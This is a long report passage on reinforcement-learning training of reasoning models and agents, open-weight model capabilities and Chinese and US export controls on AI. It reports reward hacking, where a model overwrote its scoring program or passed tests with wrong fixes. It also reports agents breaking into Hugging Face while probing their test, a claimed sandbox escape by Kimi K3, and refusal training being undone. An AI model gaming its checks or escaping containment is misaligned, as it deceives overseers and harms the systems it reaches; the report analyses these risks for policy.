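minus a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the program gains nothing by making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before, so one lucky group cannot change the model drastically. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ as high as 10 in one stage, because a low limit can throw away much of the training signal. Too high a limit can make training unstable.

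If all the answers in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, because none is better than the rest. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time produces at least one right answer in 81% of groups of 16 answers. At 0.1%, it does so in fewer than 2% of groups. The recipe therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems by luck. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not raise their AIME scores, and their answers grew longer but also more repetitive.

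The large model, R1-Zero, generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words like "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in its answers, although DeepSeek had not given it worked examples of self-correction. But R1-Zero did not develop these habits from scratch, because its base model had been trained on plenty of mathematics and code from the web, including pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

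R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then ran RL. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct answers and added 200,000 examples of other work, such as translation. It then retrained the base model on all of these examples and finished with a second round of RL. For questions without a checkable answer, that round used other models as judges, but only in its last 400 steps. Longer training with these judges could raise the model's scores from them while making it worse at programming.

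DeepSeek also described methods that had not worked, such as scoring each step of the reasoning separately, so others could avoid trying them. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, says the company "basically showed its hand".

*Nature* published the paper in September 2025, with the cost of training in its supplement. R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, which covers the RL runs and writing the examples. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the base model had cost about another $6 million. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments, and *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, challenges the cost-efficiency claims. Still, the reasoning training added only about 5% to the cost of the base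 model. DeepSeek had also published the base model's weights, so another developer with a few hundred suitable chips could start from those and pay only for the reasoning training.

### The replications

Four days after R1 came out, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues released TinyZero, which applied R1's RL recipe to a puzzle where the player combines a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, only guessed, while models with 1.5 billion or more learned to check a guess and revise it. TinyZero confirmed, for this one puzzle, that RL could produce such behaviour cheaply.

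*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) and *DAPO* (2025) are closer to full replications. Both ran RL on a 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had used for a comparison, and both slightly beat DeepSeek's 47% on AIME. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used a tenth of the training steps and *DAPO* used half. Both teams released their code and data. *DAPO*, by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also shows that DeepSeek had left a lot out of its published recipe. A first run with the plain algorithm reached only 30%, and the team needed four changes to get to 50%. One change was to discard groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, and to sample more until the batch was full.

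DeepScaleR started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers, so it combined RL with imitation. Its builders advertised that it surpassed o1-preview, the early version of o1. It scored 43.1% on AIME, and they put o1-preview at 40%, but OpenAI had reported 44.6% for o1-preview.

Two other well-known projects relied mainly on imitation. The Stanford-led s1 project trained a model on 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's reasoning models. Hugging Face's Open-R1 aimed to reproduce all of DeepSeek's pipeline, but its best-known models learned from answers R1 had written.

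| Project | Method | Starting model | Data | Cost of final training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | RL | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Number puzzles | Under $30 | Checks and revises its guesses |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 129,000 problems | Not published | 48% on AIME 2024 |
| DAPO | RL | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 17,000 problems | Not published | 50% |
| DeepScaleR | RL after imitation | R1-trained Qwen, 1.5 billion | 40,000 problems | About $4,500 | 43%, up from 29% |
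| s1 | Imitation | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1,000 worked answers | About $14 (7 chip-hours at $2) | 57% |
| Open-R1 | Imitation | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 350,000 worked answers | Not published | About level with DeepSeek's own 7-billion model |

For a model of about 32 billion parameters, imitating a stronger model works better than RL and costs far less. DeepSeek trained a model of this size both ways. The model scored 47% on AIME after RL and 72.6% after training on R1's answers. A small developer who wants a good reasoning model is therefore better off training on a stronger model's answers.

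But developers can only copy a stronger model if someone has already built it. If the leading labs had held back, the projects that ran RL from a plain base model would be a better guide to what followers could do. DeepSeek reports one experiment that comes close to this case. It ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, before o1 existed, so the pretraining data could not have included any of o1's reasoning. The RL-trained version scored 22% on AIME, compared with 8% for the instruction-tuned version from the model's original developer. RL can evidently produce some reasoning ability without a stronger model to copy, though 22% is far below o1's score.

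### From answers to actions

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because running the tests slows down training. The company did not expect these gaps to last, since it considered a training environment for tool use "not hard to build".

In March 2025, academic researchers released Search-R1, a training method that lets a model write search queries in the middle of its reasoning. Software inserts the results into the text, and the model continues from there. Training scores only the final answer, and the update excludes the inserted results because the model did not write them. The rest of the recipe is the same as for other reasoning models.

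DeepSWE, released in July 2025 by a Berkeley group and the company Together AI, extended this to programming. In each attempt, the agent gets a copy of a real program with a reported bug. It searches the files, edits them and runs commands over many turns, and it scores 1 if the program then passes its tests. The developers started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it on about 4,500 such tasks, using 64 chips for six days. That is roughly 9,200 chip-hours, which would cost about $18,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug reports, rose from 23% to 42%.

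Moonshot, a Chinese company with a much larger budget, released Kimi K2 in the same month. It pretrained the trillion-parameter model itself and trained it to use thousands of real and simulated tools. Kimi K2 scored 66% on the same test, and Moonshot published the weights.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, tested whether RL needs a data centre. For INTELLECT-2, in May 2025, contributors around the world generated the answers on their own machines. This is feasible because separate attempts do not need to exchange data while they run. The resulting model was only slightly better than the one it started from. For INTELLECT-3, in November 2025, the company went back to a single cluster and used 512 chips for about two months. At two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost around 1.5 million dollars.

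By 2026 much of the work went into making this routine. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) trains agents to fix bugs, research hard questions on the web and operate everyday applications such as shops and bank accounts. Switching from bug fixing to web search required no change to the training code. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) cites configuration files that Prime Intellect has published for training two models as software agents, so someone who wants to repeat such a run no longer has to guess the settings.

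### What agent training adds to the bill

Training a model on a mathematics problem requires only a question and an answer, but training an agent requires an environment where it can act. A coding task needs a copy of the program, the libraries it depends on, a set of tests and a *container*, a sealed-off software environment that the agent can damage without harming anything else. Researchers have automated much of this setup. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), the tasks in an early collection called SWE-Gym came from real bug reports, while SWE-smith plants bugs in working programs and has produced tens of thousands of tasks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) is part of a newer effort to generate environments for longer tasks.

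The agent also has to run many times. If an attempt takes half an hour, including the tests, then one pass through the data, with 16 attempts at each of 4,500 tasks, takes 36,000 container-hours, or about three days with 512 containers running at once. The software has to keep all the containers running, restart any that crash and prevent slow attempts from delaying the rest.

*One to More, More to One* (2026) points out that all this work often yields only one score per attempt. If two out of eight attempts fix a bug, every action in those two gets a credit of +1.73, including the pointless ones. An agent that read ten irrelevant files before finding the fault becomes more likely to read irrelevant files again. *SWE-MILE* tries to solve this by giving separate credit for milestones.

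Scoring is probably the hardest part for a newcomer to get right. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, they shrink the training signal by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves 70% of the training signal, so the model mostly just learns more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that errors do far more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the share of problems the model really solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, a small model that could overwrite its scoring program ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the tasks.

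Coding tests have many such gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack that found a wrong fix that still passed the tests in 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. A careless developer who trains on tasks like these may get an agent that is worse at programming than its scores suggest and has learned to look for ways around its tests. Experienced developers have this problem too. OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how their test worked when they broke into Hugging Face.

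### Does RL add new abilities?

If RL only brings out what the base model can already do, publishing the recipe gives followers less than the jump from 15.6% to 77.9% suggests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL does only this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt therefore solves the problem with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$.

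For example, a base model might solve one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After RL, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second. With one attempt at each, RL would raise the average success rate from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model would almost always solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because the researchers read the base model's work on 25 hard questions that it had got right at least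 once and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. Training the base model to imitate a stronger model did enable it to solve problems that it could not solve before.

However, Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that a small model, after much longer RL on varied tasks, solved some problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Yue and colleagues tested the models of early 2025, and they named longer training and many-turn interaction as ways past the limit they found. Their finding therefore applies more to cheap, public RL than to what a leading lab can do with a large budget.

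Even if RL only sharpens abilities a model already has, it matters a great deal for agents. A person who samples 128 proofs still has to find the correct one, and an agent that sends 128 emails cannot take back the bad ones. Agents need to get each step right the first time, and RL makes them better at that.

Experiments with meaningless rewards also suggest that much of the gain comes from the base model. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help other model families. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training leads Qwen to retrieve answers it has memorized. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so part of the gain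 may come from a poor starting score.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied RL to versions of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. Early versions barely improved, even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and some from the middle of pretraining reached high accuracy with random rewards. This fits the view that pretraining supplies most of the ability and RL makes it usable. The random-reward result is also a reason to distrust small replications that report a gain on a Qwen model without testing random rewards for comparison.

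### Who can do this

Anyone can now train a reasoning model that solves number puzzles. A student can make a small model noticeably better at mathematics for a few thousand dollars. A start-up or a well-funded university group can train a coding agent for tens of thousands of dollars, if it already has the training environments and people who can keep the software running. These estimates cover only the final, successful run, and a group that has never done this before should expect several failures first.

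Training a model that competes with the leaders costs far more, and the cost is rising. DeepSeek spent about 5% as much on R1's reasoning training as on its base model. By December 2025, it was spending more than 10% as much on the later stages of training a new model as on pretraining. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. The public recipe gives many people access to moderately capable agents, while the companies with the most chips use the same methods to stay ahead.

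Developers can also follow the recipe, skip safety work, and still get a model that reasons. DeepSeek tested several models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 36% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model and 12% for o1. The filter lowered R1's rate to 4%, but anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave it off. Training a model to reason does not have to produce such a high rate, since o1 is also a reasoning model, and OpenAI had worked on safety as well.

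Followers still need a base model. Nearly all of the small projects started from Qwen models that the Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained and given away, and INTELLECT-3 started from another Chinese company's open model. If these companies had kept their weights private, DeepSeek's recipe would have been useful mainly to developers who could pay for pretraining.

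## 2025–2026: open weights follow the leaders by months

The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing model weights through most of 2026. Anyone who downloads one of their models can put a scaffold around it and run an agent that no provider monitors. How much that agent can do depends on how far open models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and offer only hosted access.

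### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to measure how far open models had lagged on each day since 1 January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which no model was clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April and scored 151.6. The best closed models had scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 started five months behind. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

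The average lag was four months. That figure favors open models, because Epoch AI resampled its test data many times and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in only 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, as in the Kimi example, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

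Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run a machine-learning test called WeirdML, measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The lag was 4 to 6 months on nine public tests and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. Part of that difference may come from how the private tests are run. Private testers often rent open models from outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

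The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more direct evidence on hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse.

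The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
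| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |

The simulated network attack is the closest of these tasks to an agent's work, and small differences in reliability adding up over many steps would explain the longer lag there. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. AISI also did little to elicit the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

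These measurements show different trends. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four, and the WeirdML group found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. All of them measure leads that open models have already closed, so they don't show how long an open model will take to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which AISI counted among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

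A model can also trail the leaders by months and still be good enough to use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

### The hardware

The largest open models are too big to run on a home computer. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A top consumer graphics card holds 32, so a user would need more than 30 cards just to load the model. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer card match the frontier within a year.

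People who can't wait a year can rent access to a hosted model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its network attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The hosting company could monitor the agent, but a customer who dislikes its rules can use the same model through another host.

### What the developer gives up

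If the espionage group of 2025 had run an open model on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no traffic to watch and no accounts to close. The safeguards inside an open model are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can reverse this by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This training only has to stop the refusals, because the model can already hack. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with V4-Pro, because when it occasionally refused a task, they could just ask again.

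A developer can't correct a mistake in an open model after release either. Moonshot could publish a safer version, but people who preferred the old one would keep using it.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. AISI and CAISI tested the model together before the weights came out.

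*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. In a separate test of 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never got its own code to run on the target, whereas the best models did so about 20 times.

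The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions would refuse much of this work. The institutes did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. But the 10% estimate comes from one success in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody has given it initial access.

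The weights were public by early August. Insurance Journal (2026) reported a claim by the American firm Frontier Security that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment built with AISI's free software. AISI, which had no part in the test, said the firm had offered no evidence and blamed the firm's setup of the software.

### Making open models safer before release

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 and held back the weights to finish safety work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi). The company reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, then published the weights in August. The warnings protected those organisations, but the model could still find other weaknesses. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks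 for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its code, but users had not yet received them.

A more lasting method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. If a model has learned how to make a toxin but has been trained not to explain it, a little retraining is enough to get the answer, whereas a model that never learned it has to be taught. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not suffer. Methods applied after pretraining had failed more than ten times sooner.

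The same study found that the filtered models could still use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt. An agent with a search tool can therefore look up what its developer left out, if that information is online.

Filtering is probably less effective against hacking than against biological weapons. A model can be a good office assistant without details of dangerous viruses, but to program well it has to understand how software fails. The Firefox attacks started from fixes published to protect users. Removing examples of attacks may still make a model slower or less reliable at them, so attackers would at least need more time or more attempts.

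### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft also protects trade secrets, which may matter as much to Beijing.

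Companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, as the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) explains:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. No Chinese model released by 20 October had come close, and the largest had used about a fifth of that.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3. A developer could avoid this test by building a slightly smaller model.
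- It ranks among the world's top ten. The draft does not say whose ranking counts, and a high place for safety or number of users could be enough.

Two of these thresholds are fixed, but the ranking moves with the field, so some Chinese models will probably always meet it.

The draft has separate entries for agents. It would ban the export of high-performance agents for sensitive settings such as defence and core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It would also ban the export of some AI tools that write malicious code. Other agents would need a licence if they met certain standards for planning, accuracy and operating other software. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm JT&N, stresses that being an agent would not be enough by itself. The rules on models matter more than these entries. A foreign programmer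 who has the weights can write the scaffold, so the entries may do little to stop foreigners from building agents.

Those draft rules have large exceptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use a controlled model through an app or API. The rules would not cover anything already public. New open-weight releases would get a simplified licence, which the state newspaper Global Times describes in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) as "immediate approval upon filing". If the licence works that way, Chinese developers could keep releasing open weights, but the government would get advance notice of releases and a procedure that it could later tighten.

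The ministries do not seem to have adopted the draft by early December. The consultation ended on 15 November, and Akin wrote five days later that the scope of the controls remained unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls them a proposal, though the firm seems to have written it during the consultation.

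One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. ChinaTalk notes that the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

### Qwen4-Max and the other autumn models

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the day after the consultation ended and kept its weights closed. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it would have needed a licence under the draft. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, although Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API. Alibaba also promised smaller versions of Qwen4 soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to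 US rivals*. The draft may have influenced the decision, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since people who want to use it have to buy access.

Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to improve attack skills and kept data on finding and fixing flaws. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Tencent and Moonshot had also reduced the offensive abilities of their new models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. They quote the founder of a Chinese AI safety company, who called removing such data a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness.

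A model can be worse at breaking into networks and still be very good at other tasks its user sets. In charts that Alibaba published, Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work by typing commands into a computer, compared with 59.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### The argument in the United States

People in the United States disagree about whether the government should restrict open weights. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". Anthropic has kept its weights closed and gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work, which lets them repair weaknesses before others have a comparable model. Publishing such a model's weights would end that head start. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models, so they would gain from restrictions on open competitors.

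The other side has commercial interests too. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, founded the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and others. The alliance argues that security teams need AI they can inspect, alter and run themselves (summarised in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks restrictions would do more harm than the models because they would reduce competition and make it easier for a government to control access to information.

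Events in 2026 offer some support for open weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Fable's customers also learned in June that a hosted model can become unavailable overnight, which can't happen to a model on their own machines.

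The main disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face has plenty of engineers who know how to use an open model in an emergency, so its success is little evidence that hospitals could do the same. Papadatos's objection is a good reason not to publish the most capable hacking models before defenders have had time to prepare, but a much weaker reason to restrict models that are no better at hacking than those already public.

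An American restriction would also miss most of the strongest open models. When the WeirdML group repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models, the results from July 2024 onward hardly changed, so Chinese companies have largely led among open models since then.

### If China stopped publishing weights

For the same reason, a decision by Beijing to stop new releases would matter far more. The measured lag would then grow by almost a month every month, so a six-month lag would become about 18 months after a year, unless somebody else published better weights. OpenAI and Google have published open models, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 5 points lower on Epoch AI's index than an open Qwen model released 11 days earlier. In March 2026 Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral and other companies to build open frontier models, which could partly replace the Chinese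 supply.

People who already have Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would lose nothing. They could write better scaffolds and train the models further with RL, as the Berkeley group did with a Qwen model. Improving a model as large as Kimi K3 would take far more hardware than that, and further training may not make up for a much weaker base model. An attacker with an old model would also face software that defenders had checked with newer models, though many hospitals and small firms leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for years.

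Closing the weights would mainly hold back people who can't afford to train a model, such as hobbyists, university groups and most criminals. Rich companies and states could still train their own models or copy closed ones by training on their outputs, as critics accuse Moonshot of doing for Kimi K3. Foreign customers could still run agents on Qwen4-Max through its API, but Alibaba could see what the agents did and cut them off.

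## 2022–2026: chip export controls and which states can train agents

A developer who can't get anyone else's weights has to pretrain a model before building an agent, and pretraining a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep these chips from China. The newest rule is meant to "undermine the ability" of companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The controls depend mainly on where a company is headquartered, so they do not restrain a reckless developer in California.

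### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires a licence to export chips above a performance limit. Its main measure is *total processing performance* (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{operations per second, in trillions} \times \text{bits per number}.$$

Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives roughly the total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 listed in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chips can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the number of bits gives about the same TPP for either length.

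AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked right beside the processor, because a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. BIS also restricts sales of the machines that make advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan, which build many of these machines, adopted similar limits in 2023. These controls make it harder for Huawei and other Chinese designers to produce their own replacements for Nvidia's chips.

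The US also claims authority over goods made abroad. Under its *foreign direct product rule*, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can need an American licence if its makers used certain American technology, software or machines. The rule covers Nvidia's chips and can also cover chips designed by a Chinese company but made in Taiwan.

### The changes since 2022

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded both a processing limit and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train R1. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed as a criterion, so the H800 needed a licence too. The 2023 changes also extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese companies operating abroad,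 according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration greatly expanded the controls. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for countries the administration considered safe, and for the first time controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. BIS did not formally repeal most of the rule, including the control on weights, until November 2026.

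Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, with about 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). The US government halted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By October, Beijing was urging Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters had to show that American customers would not have to wait longer, limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of its American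 shipments, and have an American laboratory test the chips. BIS still presumed that it would refuse applications to supply Chinese companies outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

By the end of May 2026, the US had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Three unnamed people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

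Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, this time because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October. That would be only $4,000 per chip, unless Nvidia had not yet counted most of the sales. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, has since returned as chief executive, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*, so the halt may not last.

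Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries until BIS restricted this on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives companies from embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Suppliers have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. A data centre that already exceeds the limit has 90 days to get a licence, or it may have trouble buying chips in future. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

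The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not left the country. Its legal basis is also open to dispute, like that of the June directive on Anthropic's models. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported the bill that would give it power over remote access. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals.

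### What a chip limit binds

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP, one of the thresholds in China's draft export rules. An H100 can do at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. The number of chip-hours is then

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3600} \approx 69 \text{ million}.$$

With 30,000 chips, this takes about 96 days. At two dollars per chip-hour, it costs about 139 million dollars.

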